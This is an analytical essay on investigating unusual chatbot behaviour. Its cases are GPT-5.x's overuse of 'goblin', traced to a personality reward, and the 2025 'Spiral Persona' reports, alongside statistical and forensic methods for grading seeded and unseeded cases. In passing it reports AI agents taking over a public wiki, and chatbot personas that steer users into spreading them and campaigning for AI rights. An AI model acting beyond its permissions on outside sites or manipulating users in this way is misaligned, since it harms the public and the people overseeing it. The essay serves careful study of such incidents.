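OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking which words and phrases it overused. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

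Those percentages do not show how common the words were. A rise from 4 to 11 replies is 175% whether it is out of a hundred or a million. Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists absolute rates and confidence intervals among the details missing from OpenAI's account. At the time, OpenAI did not think the rise looked especially alarming.

Complaints grew with GPT-5.4. In March 2026, in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on the technology forum Hacker News, the user pants2 quoted three mentions of goblins from four messages, including "legal goblins", and linked to two Reddit threads about it. OpenAI's staff had noticed too, and this time they checked which conversations contained the words. Many came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered, which added a system prompt asking for a playful, "unapologetically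 nerdy" mentor.

### The count that outsiders lack

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rate:

relative rate = (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. One response can contain several mentions, so the difference in the share of responses containing the word may be smaller or larger. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins did so twice on average, and other responses that mentioned them did so only once, the share of responses containing the word would be about 39 times as high among Nerdy responses.

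Only OpenAI knew that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses. An outsider might have learned from complaints that two thirds of the goblins came from Nerdy, but could not have told whether that share was unusual without knowing Nerdy's share of all responses. Disproportionality analysis could not have supplied that figure because it uses only complaints.

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. This argument is weak on its own, because users choose their personality. People who enjoy fantasy games may prefer Nerdy, and may also be quick to adopt internet slang. Comparing model versions within each personality is more informative. PC Gamer's *‘Where the goblins came from’* gives figures from OpenAI's chart for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

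| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If these figures are changes in rate, the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and all other traffic changed as Default did, then goblins appeared only about three times as often in Nerdy responses as in other responses under GPT-5.2. Users' tastes could explain a threefold gap, but they are unlikely to have changed enough between two versions to explain its growth to 78-fold.

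### Tracing the habit through training

OpenAI next looked for something in training that favoured the words. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

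Comparing answers to the same task is a good control, because a fantasy story will contain more goblins than an answer to a tax question whatever the reward favours. But OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, so the percentage could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, chance alone would match or beat the first result about 1% of the time and the second almost never. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style in which the word was common. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again would distinguish these two explanations.

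The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests the habit had spread beyond the personality OpenAI was rewarding. These were training samples, so ChatGPT users copying one another could not have caused the rise. But another part of training might have raised both rates, and OpenAI does not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

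The training result is also hard to reconcile with the figures from ChatGPT, where mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under Default. The two measurements may cover different models or periods, or other instructions in ChatGPT may have limited the habit. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Outside experiments show that this kind of spread is possible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to say "goblin" under 15 system prompts, one prompt at a time, then tested each trained model under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. When the models were trained under some of the other prompts, the habit mostly stayed with the training prompt. This habit and three others tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state closer to its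 default one, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The experiment trained the models on example answers full of goblins rather than on a reward, so it supports OpenAI's explanation without testing it directly.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Answers that models produce during reinforcement learning can become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate text. If those answers mention goblins, fine-tuning teaches the habit again, without the reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

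This is the least tested part of the explanation. OpenAI does not say how many examples the search found or how many it would expect in ordinary text. Finding the examples also does not show how much they changed the model. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the creature examples and one without, would measure their effect.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the personality removed its system prompt but not what the model had already learned.

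The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. The model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left Nerdy traffic out of the comparison. By then, the habit did not depend on the Nerdy prompt.

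When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the words in Codex but didn't remove the model's underlying tendency to use them. The April account gives no results from a model trained after OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. If a later model mentions goblins less often, it will still be hard to tell which of the two changes did more.

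### After the instruction became public

The instruction was in [a document OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub], according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. It was circulating widely by 28 April, when Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog. That publicity came too late to explain the rise OpenAI measured in November or the complaints on Hacker News in March. The evidence for those months points to a common source in training.

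Reports from 28 April onwards are harder to interpret. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on LessWrong, describes users experimenting with "goblin mode" as soon as the instruction spread. One prompt, copied from a tweet, asked for a creature beginning with G and added "you know what to write". A commenter on the post had told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins, and goblins and tiny hats then appeared every other turn. OpenAI later published a command for running Codex without the instruction, which gave curious users another way to look for goblins.

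All of this could have added user-seeded cases and jokes to the reports, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. Bogdanovici notes that OpenAI did not measure how much users contributed by imitating the model's style. The prompt from the tweet may not have contributed much, since GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" in ten attempts without a system prompt, though ten attempts do not rule out a rate of up to about 26%.

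### What an outsider could have worked out

Public evidence was enough to make a common source the leading explanation before OpenAI published its own. People were complaining about the same word weeks before OpenAI's instruction against goblins spread, and several linked it to a new model. Arena, a website where people compare AI models, plotted the use of creature words in its own traffic and found the pattern across successive GPT models. Arena did not use OpenAI's instruction, so its data provided an independent check.

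Old chats could also help date the habit. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the blogger Ace Linguist reports searching their own conversations and finding "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a reply from GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Both came well before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before November 2025. A few old examples show that the model already used the words, but not when it began to overuse them. Ace Linguist wondered whether the words came from Tumblr and Reddit posts in the training data, which could explain how the models picked them up before any reward favoured them. OpenAI leaves that question open, and nobody has tested the Tumblr and Reddit explanation.

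The complaints were weaker evidence than their number suggested. The Hacker News post quotes ChatGPT's replies without the prompts, so readers cannot check whether the user had mentioned goblins first. Several people agreed in the same thread, but they were not independent witnesses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that replies in one thread share exposure and context.

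Identifying the cause was much harder. Commenters suggested that goblins were an efficient metaphor for messy problems, or a watermark that OpenAI had made too noticeable. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few people rating answers had liked goblin metaphors and that training had exaggerated their preference. His guess was close to OpenAI's explanation, although OpenAI blamed the Nerdy reward and did not mention raters. Before OpenAI published its findings, outsiders had little reason to prefer Alexander's guess to the others.

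Simple experiments could even mislead. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten attempts at each prompt. When asked for a favourite word beginning with G and ending with N, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The post presents the results as evidence against training on human feedback as the cause. But one-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and the tests did not include the Nerdy prompt. The second condition used the Codex system prompt, which included an instruction to avoid goblins.

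An outsider could have found the connection with Nerdy by asking users which personality they had selected. Suppose an investigator had surveyed 40 people whose latest ChatGPT reply mentioned a goblin and 40 whose latest reply did not. If their answers had matched OpenAI's figures, about 27 people in the first group would have been using Nerdy, compared with one in the second. A gap that large would have been obvious even if the sample was somewhat biased. The investigator would have had to run the survey before mid-March, while users could still check their selection.

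### Queries that protect users' privacy

Much of what outsiders need from a developer is a few totals, which do not require anyone outside the company to read private conversations:

| Query | What the developer would publish | What it would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | The first week and model version in which the behaviour appeared, or exceeded its usual rate | Whether it came before an update or a seed prompt |
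| Rate by version | Responses with the behaviour and total responses, by version and personality | Whether a change to the model or its instructions increased it |
| Sessions with a known seed | The share of affected sessions in which the seed came first, and how often the seed worked | How many cases copying could explain |
| Word used first by the user | The share of affected sessions in which the user introduced the word or idea | How often the model was echoing the user |

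The date of first occurrence is most useful for an invented name or an unusual phrase. "Goblin" has always appeared in fairy tales, so the date when its rate began to climb would be more informative.

Queries like these could have measured the effect of the publicity in April. For example, there might have been 1,000 ChatGPT sessions a day containing a goblin before the instruction spread, including 100 in which the user introduced the word, and 1,600 a day afterwards, including 650 in which the user did. Sessions in which the model mentioned goblins first would then have risen only from 900 to 950, so users would account for nearly all the increase. The developer would also need to search for "goblin mode" and for prompts, like the one about creatures beginning with G, that can elicit a goblin without naming one. The search could miss paraphrased seeds, so the measured share of seeded sessions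 would be a minimum.

Even totals can expose someone if they are small. The developer could, for example, withhold any count below 20. It could also refuse pairs of queries that differ by only a few users, since subtracting one answer from the other would reveal what those users had done.

The logs may not cover every user. OpenAI already uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of misbehaviour and groups the results by theme. It does this only for users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. A rate calculated from those conversations needs a denominator from the same group, and it may not hold for users who opted out.

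### Checking a developer's own investigation

OpenAI chose which words to count, which comparisons to run and which results to publish. Its conclusion is more credible because it blamed its own training instead of its users. But admitting that a model mentions goblins too often does a company little damage, and a developer has more reason to publish selectively when the behaviour is harmful.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers were able to reconstruct deleted pages from the wiki's edit history because the agents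 had written to a public site, whereas private ChatGPT conversations leave no such public record.

Later that month, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing such cases sooner, even before it has fully explained or fixed them (Pearl, 2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*). Earlier disclosure gives outsiders a better chance to test a behaviour before the model changes, but the company still decides what counts as a case and what to release.

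An auditor working inside the developer's systems could check the numbers without removing any conversations from them. The auditor would define what counts as a case before seeing any results, rerun the queries, and read a random sample of matches to see how many were real cases. Planting 100 test conversations in the logs would show how many cases the search misses. To check a claim about training, the auditor would also need the reward scores and the number of datasets behind a figure such as 76.2%.

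## Combining the evidence into a graded verdict

Two investigators can have the same counts, dates, prompts and test results and still disagree, because each is answering a different question. Public discussion of odd chatbot behaviour often merges three questions:

- Does the behaviour ever arise without a seed prompt?
- What share of the reported cases was seeded?
- What caused the number of cases to rise?

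One well-documented unseeded case is enough to show that the behaviour can arise without a seed. Suppose a user's account export shows a chatbot claiming to be trapped during a conversation about tax, and neither the user's messages nor their reading had suggested the idea. That finding would stand even if copied prompts turned up later. But the case doesn't show what share of the other reports were seeded, which could be 1% or 99%, and it doesn't explain a sudden rise in reports.

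The share of seeded cases doesn't reveal the cause of a rise either. In both of these invented examples, cases double from 50 in June to 100 in July, and 60% of July's cases are seeded:

| | Seeded, June | Seeded, July | Unseeded, June | Unseeded, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt spreads | 10 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| An update changes the model | 50 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Seeded cases account for all the growth when the prompt spreads, but only a fifth of it when the model changes. An investigator who looked only at July could not tell the two apart, because the figure is 60% in both.

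Medicine safety monitoring also treats single cases and groups of cases differently. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), the WHO's partner in this work, has one system for grading a single report. According to its *Clinical assessment*, the UMC judges a series of reports by the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations for deciding whether an association is causal.

### Weighing a finding with a likelihood ratio

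Forensic scientists often express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding would be under two competing explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if explanation A is true ÷ probability of the finding if explanation B is true

A ratio above 1 supports A, one below 1 supports B, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that multiplying the odds before the finding by the ratio gives the odds after it. If the odds that a user copied a prompt are 1 to 100, a finding with a ratio of 800 raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. It is a mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, to read the ratio itself as the odds and conclude that copying is 800 times as likely as not.

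The table applies the method to three findings, with invented probabilities:

| Finding | Explanation A | Explanation B | Probability under A and B | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt has the same odd typo as a known seed | The user copied that version | The user wrote the prompt independently | 80% and 0.1% | 800 | 0.2 |
| A case took place before the first known seed | The behaviour can arise without a seed | It needs a seed | 60% and 5% | 12 | 0.4 |
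| A case appears in 300 clean sessions with ordinary openings | The behaviour can arise without a seed | It needs a seed | 27.5% and 2% | 14 | 0.7 |

For the typo, the figure of 80% is below 100% because some copiers correct it, and the 0.1% is above zero because some people make the same mistake independently. If the investigator had recovered both prompts from screenshots with the same text-recognition software, the chance of a false match might be 5%, and the ratio would fall from 800 to 16.

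For the early case, the 5% covers a wrong date or a seed that circulated privately before anyone posted it. An account export can rule out only the wrong date.

The table's figures for the clean sessions are based on two assumptions. The first is that the behaviour appears in one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, which gives a 26% chance of at least one real case in 300. The second is a 2% chance that the scorers mistake an ordinary reply for a case. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the ratio for a positive result would be only about 1.1, because a scoring mistake would be much more likely than a real case. This is why an unmistakable transcript is stronger evidence than an ambiguous one.

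All these probabilities are judgements, and another investigator might choose different ones. Some critics argue that the theory behind the likelihood ratio covers a person's own decisions and does not justify handing an expert's ratio to somebody else. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reject that conclusion in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. For chatbot reports, publishing both probabilities partly meets the objection, since readers can replace either one and recalculate the ratio.

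Verbal labels can overstate a ratio. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of photographs for which most examiners reported "strong support" for a match. The calculated ratio was about 27, but a European scale uses that phrase only for ratios of 10,000 to 1,000,000. It is safer to state the ratio in a plain sentence, such as "an early case is about 12 times as likely if the behaviour can arise without a seed".

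### Counting the same fact twice

Ratios can be multiplied only if they compare the same two explanations. The typo is evidence about one user's prompt, while the clean sessions are evidence about the model, so multiplying their ratios (800 × 14) is meaningless. The ratios for the early case and the clean sessions do compare the same two explanations, so if they rest on separate evidence, their combined ratio is 12 × 14 = 168.

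Each new ratio must also account for the findings already counted. Suppose five posts describe a chatbot's unprompted claim to be trapped, and an investigator gives each a ratio of 4. Multiplying them gives 4⁵ = 1,024. But if four of the posts were based on the screenshot in the fifth, they would probably have appeared whether or not the claim was unprompted. Each of those four then has a ratio of about 1, and the product of all five is about 4. If the screenshot is forged, none of the five posts is good evidence for the claim.

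Courts have made the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. *Statistics and probability for advocates* (Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy, 2019) describes a case that followed a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematics professor multiplied the probabilities of six features of the suspects and their car, including 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache and 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the court convicted a couple who matched the description. But men with beards usually have moustaches too, so including the moustache should have lowered the probability by much less than a factor of four. An appeal court overturned the conviction, partly because the features were not independent and the probabilities were guesses.

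In the Netherlands, an expert calculated a 1 in 324 million probability that the nurse Lucia de Berk had been on duty by chance at so many deaths and resuscitations. The expert had combined the probabilities for separate incidents incorrectly and used wrong data about her shifts. Statisticians who allowed for natural variation later put the probability at 1 in 26. The court had also used two apparent poisonings to support weaker evidence of other murders. When a review cast doubt on the poisonings, the other charges lost that support, and de Berk was acquitted in 2010.

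The University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* recommends drawing a diagram of how the evidence is interdependent before calculating anything. A simpler precaution is to write beside each finding the record it relies on. An investigator might then notice that "the case came before the seed" and "the user could not have seen the seed" both depend on a single timestamp.

### Auditing a sample of reports

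Likelihood ratios help with particular findings, but estimating the share of seeded cases requires a sample. Suppose an investigator has 200 reports, with duplicates removed, and draws 60 at random. The investigator can trace the prompt's origin in 45 of them, using the evidence of prompt ancestry and exposure described earlier. Of those, 27 were seeded and 18 were not.

The estimate is 27 ÷ 45 = 60%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval that works well for samples of this size:

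interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 45 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from about 45% to 73%. It accounts for sampling error, but it assumes that the 15 untraceable reports resemble the other 45.

To see how much that assumption matters, the investigator can count all 15 as unseeded and then all 15 as seeded:

| Treatment of the 15 untraceable reports | Seeded share of the sample | 95% interval |
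|---|---|---|
| Left out | 27 of 45, or 60% | 45% to 73% |
| All unseeded | 27 of 60, or 45% | 33% to 58% |
| All seeded | 42 of 60, or 70% | 57% to 80% |

The share within the sample must therefore lie between 45% and 70%. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to about 33% to 80%. The margins for sampling error are slightly too wide for describing only the 200 reports, because the sample contains nearly a third of them. A standard correction would narrow the margins by about 16%.

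*Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had a milder version of this problem. Of its 50 side-effect reports, it excluded five because their dates made the order of events impossible. In 35 of the remaining 45 (78%), the main suspect drug named in the report matched an expert panel's choice. Counting the excluded five all as mismatches or all as matches would give 70% or 80%, a much narrower range than in the chatbot audit, where a quarter of the sample is missing.

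The five reports were also not missing by chance, since someone had recorded the dates badly. Untraceable chatbot reports are unlikely to be a random selection either. One link to a forum post may be enough to trace a seeded case, whereas an unseeded case needs a full transcript and a credible account of what the user had read, so more of the unseeded cases may be untraceable. But seeded cases can be hard to trace too. People who copied a prompt and want the reply to look spontaneous may crop the screenshot and ignore the investigator's messages, and prompts shared in private groups leave little public evidence.

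Two quite different samples could have produced the audit's figures:

| True make-up of the 60 reports | Seeded reports traced | Unseeded reports traced | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seeded, 30 unseeded | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) | 60% seeded |
| 40 seeded, 20 unseeded | 27 (68%) | 18 (90%) | 60% seeded |

Drawing more reports would not solve this, because the same kinds of report would go missing. Trying to trace the 15 already missing is usually a better use of time. If a second round of messages traced ten of them and three proved to be seeded, the sample would have 30 seeded reports and five unknowns. The possible range for the seeded share would narrow to between 50% and 58%.

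The audit's results apply only to the 200 reports, not to everyone who encountered the behaviour, because people may be more likely to post seeded cases than unseeded ones, or the reverse. To learn what caused a rise, the investigator would need to audit reports from before and after it, as in the June and July example.

### Grades for individual cases

An audit also needs a consistent way to decide which cases were seeded. Medicine safety has a widely used model in the WHO-UMC system, which grades how likely it is that a drug caused a patient's reaction. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, list its six categories:

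- Certain: the timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the reaction, it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug, and it is a recognised effect. If necessary, it also returns when the patient takes the drug again.
- Probable: the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable.
- Possible: the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction.
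- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- Conditional: the assessor needs more data or is still examining it.
- Unassessable: the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it.

Experts often disagree when they apply these grades. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had pairs of raters grade 48 cases and found a kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.61. The raters agreed completely on "definite", their name for "certain", but used it for only four cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.55 for "probable" and 0.60 for "possible". In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) found a kappa of 0.36 among a hospital pharmacist and three pharmacy students. They also note that grading sorts uncertainty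 into categories without reducing it.

A fixed set of questions does not necessarily work better than judgement. When Mouton and colleagues tried a flowchart on the same cases, kappa fell to 0.27, and all four raters felt it steered them towards "probable" when they thought a case was definite. Practice seems more useful. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts missed their target of 0.50 in a first trial. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.64 on new cases and 0.76 in the main study.

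A scale for chatbot cases can borrow the idea of graded evidence while asking only where the prompt or idea came from:

| Grade | Evidence needed | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded, documented | The transcript contains the seed or its idea, and a dated record shows that the user had it beforehand | Proof that the record is false or later than the conversation |
| Seeded, probable | The prompt shares arbitrary details with an earlier seed that the user could have seen | Up: a saved post or message containing the seed. Down: a draft by the user that predates it |
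| Mixed | Good evidence of both, such as a behaviour that began unprompted and grew after the user pasted a seed | Evidence that one of the two parts did not happen |
| Unseeded, probable | A full transcript with no seed, and a credible user who recalls no exposure | Up: records that support the user's memory. Down: a relevant post in the browser history |
| Unseeded, documented | A transcript confirmed by the developer's systems, with memory and custom instructions checked, and dated records that leave no plausible route for a seed | An older copy of the seed in a group the user belonged to |
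| Cannot be assessed | The prompt or other essential information is missing or contradictory | A full transcript or a reply from the user |

Even a verdict of "unseeded, documented" is not certain, because nobody can record everything a person has seen or heard. If an account export is still pending, the case can carry a dated provisional note, similar to WHO-UMC's "conditional" category.

Reproducing the behaviour in a clean session should not change an individual report's grade. It shows that the model can behave that way without a seed, but the user may still have pasted one. A grade of "seeded" also does not mean that the seed caused the reply. Establishing that requires tests with and without the seed.

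"Mixed" should not be used for cases that nobody can decide. Li sorted six viral themes from Moltbook into similar groups and put claims of a secret language under "mixed". But Li could not classify the first account by its timing, and the theme's decline after the platform's outage was too small to settle the matter, so "cannot be assessed" would have been a better grade. Li also first classed hostility to humanity as mixed, because the first account's timing was neither clearly regular nor clearly irregular, but then counted it as human-driven because it declined so sharply after the outage. Such a decline proves little, so it was not a good reason to change the grade.

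Two people should practise on cases outside the audit, grade each audited case separately, and publish how often they disagreed. The verdict on the whole cluster can then answer each question in its own sentence, for example: "The behaviour can arise without the seed, as it did in two documented cases. Between 45% and 70% of the sampled reports were seeded. The cause of July's rise remains unknown."

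### Publishing the verdict without adding cases

Readers can check such a verdict only if they know how the investigator reached it. The published account should include every version of the case definition, the dates and platforms of the search, and how many reports the investigator excluded at each stage and why. It should also define the grades. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* suggests a glossary for any scale of certainty and a discussion of whether missing or irrelevant information may have affected the analysis.

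The users need protection, particularly if they may be unwell. Removing a username is not enough if anyone can find the original post by searching for a quoted sentence. Paraphrasing the user's words and giving approximate dates makes the post harder to find. The investigator should ask before quoting private conversations, and remember that someone who agrees during a crisis may regret it later.

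*The Rise of Parasitic AI* leaves out details of particular users' delusions, partly to avoid drawing hostile attention to them. But a footnote says the author has one man's real name and location "if someone wants to follow up on this". It would be safer to keep such details out of print and contact a suitable service privately if someone seems to be in danger.

Publishing a working seed can create more of the incidents under investigation. If 20,000 people read the account, 1% try the prompt and it works half the time, there will be 100 new incidents, half as many as the 200 reports in the audit. Later interviews will also be less informative because more users will have seen the seed. The text may also enter the training data of future models.

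Withholding a prompt's text achieves little if the prompt is harmless or already widely known. If it could harm people and is not yet widely known, the investigator can withhold the text and describe what the prompt asks for, how long it is, which models it works on and how often. The investigator can also publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who already has a copy of the prompt can calculate its hash and check for a match, but the hash does not reveal the text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the investigator should explain how to normalise the text first.

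Other researchers still need the exact words to repeat the experiment, since a paraphrase might fail because it changes the one phrase that triggers the behaviour. Withholding the text also lets a careless investigator avoid scrutiny. A university or similar body could hold the seeds and full transcripts and give them to researchers who agree not to repost them, to test only in clean sessions, and to protect the users' identities. Someone other than the original investigator should decide who gets access, so that critics are not excluded. The developer should receive the seed immediately, because it may be able to fix the weakness.

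Controlled access is slower than open publication and tends to favour people with institutional backing. A researcher without it could instead send the holder a test plan. The holder would run the tests and publish the number of cases for each prompt and model, including results that contradict the original verdict.

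## The spiral personas of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbot had typically taken a name, claimed a form of self-awareness and started talking about spirals and recursion. The researcher Adele Lopez described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and called these characters "Spiral Personas". People still disagree about whether they arose separately in many conversations or spread through shared prompts.

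In a typical case, the user introduced the persona on Reddit, often in several forums about AI sentience at once. The user then gradually stopped posting about earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote most of the new posts. The personas shared terms such as "Flame" for their self-awareness, "Flamebearer" for the user and "Ache", which apparently meant having no memory from one conversation to the next. In about 30% of cases, according to Lopez's *Parasitic AI* (CivAI, March 2026), the persona began to direct a project, such as founding a forum, writing a manifesto or campaigning for AI rights.

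### How 115 cases became 10,000

Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases. When readers asked about the total number of cases, she estimated 2,000 to 10,000 but said she was "not at all confident" of the figure. She had covered about half of a list of relevant Reddit communities, so doubling her count to include the other half gives only 230. The rest of the estimate has to come from cases she saw but did not record, other platforms, and people who never posted.

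Later accounts give only the upper figure, about 10,000 cases. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) describes the number as uncertain. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, writes that Lopez "a recensé" (counted) that many, which presents a guess as a count. An investigator who found all three sources would still have only one estimate.

Even 10,000 cases would be rare among ChatGPT users. Lopez used a figure of about 800 million users, so her range works out to between one user in 400,000 and one in 80,000.

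The way Lopez found cases also limits what they can show. She relied mainly on Reddit, including forums where users could read about each other's personas, so her sample probably overrepresents people who had been exposed to the idea. She also considers triangular alchemical symbols a good sign of such a persona. If the symbols helped her decide which accounts to count, that partly explains their frequency among her cases. A chatbot that claimed to be awake but used no symbols and talked about something other than spirals would have been easier to miss. Lopez did notice some personas that rejected spirals, so the theme was not a strict requirement.

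A safer case definition would leave out the spirals and symbols. It would also separate three behaviours: mystical talk, the appearance of a lasting named persona, and attempts to get the user to spread that persona. A finding about one may not apply to the others.

### The surge of April 2025

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a trickle in the next few months, and a surge at the start of April. The main dates are:

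| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o |
| Start of April 2025 | Reports of awakened personas surge |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT gains the ability to remember past chats |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o that many people criticise as sycophantic |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, then restores it within days |
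| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The surge began weeks before the release of the sycophantic version that many people blamed. Lopez considers the 27 March update a likelier cause. She traced nearly every case to ChatGPT. A rare exception was a user who seemed to have used only DeepSeek. A common source would produce this kind of sudden start in one company's product, almost a year after the model's release.

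The dates are not precise enough for this argument. Lopez published no daily or weekly counts, and users often described an awakening some time after it happened. If they misremembered the date by two weeks, the surge could have followed the memory feature instead of the March update. Lopez also writes that users began publishing seed prompts around the time of the surge. A seed that spread in early April could have caused the surge, especially if it worked best on the updated model.

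The claim that there was almost nothing before January 2025 also depends on what counts as a case. On 14 February 2025, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* described an AI-generated religion that already had devotees and its own crypto token. Its source was an article from 21 January, so the people involved must have started before then. Readers of Lopez's post named similar earlier cases, including Microsoft's Sydney persona and Google's chatbot LaMDA. Lopez replied that the new part was the "life-cycle", in which a persona and its user go from awakening to evangelism, and she reworded her claim. Her distinction is reasonable, but it means the themes were already circulating before the surge.

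Earlier cases would also have been harder to find. Lopez reports that users often started their own forums after general ones removed their posts. Before those forums existed, someone with an awakened chatbot had fewer places to describe it.

Many people could have come across the idea outside Reddit. In *Spiralware*, Pollak describes "The Architect", a custom version of ChatGPT that the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant announced to about 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. By some accounts, Grant had trained it on his writings about sacred geometry. It told people about their past lives in similar language, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could use it for free.

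Pollak, who studies delusions associated with AI, treats The Architect as an early example of a commercial trend and does not trace any of Lopez's cases to it. But custom versions can mislead anyone reading transcripts. Their creators write the instructions in advance, so a user can type an ordinary greeting and receive a mystical reply. The transcript would then appear to show an awakening without a seed, even though the creator had written one into the instructions.

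### Gemma, Claude and the missing prompts

TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced behaviour resembling Spiralism, her name for the personas' quasi-religious ideas, in Gemma 3 4B. This small Google model has a training cutoff of August 2024, months before the wave began. Because Google made it, the result also suggests that the tendency does not depend entirely on what OpenAI did to GPT-4o.

The result is hard to interpret because the article gives neither Lopez's prompts nor the number of attempts. If she asked Gemma about its spiral nature, the model may have followed her lead. If she used a seed from 2025, the trial shows that the seed works on a model that had never encountered the wave, but user-seeded contagion would also require that. A more useful test would use questions about the model's memory or identity that don't mention spirals or awakening, and would include conversations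 on unrelated subjects for comparison.

One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* gave two models, Qwen3 and o3, text from a program that generates new-age nonsense, and both replied with more mysticism. Text made by scrambling two occult books word by word did not have this effect on any model the reader tried, perhaps because it was too incoherent. The tests were few and informal, but the prompt that worked had not come from the spiral communities, so a mystical subject may be enough to produce such replies.

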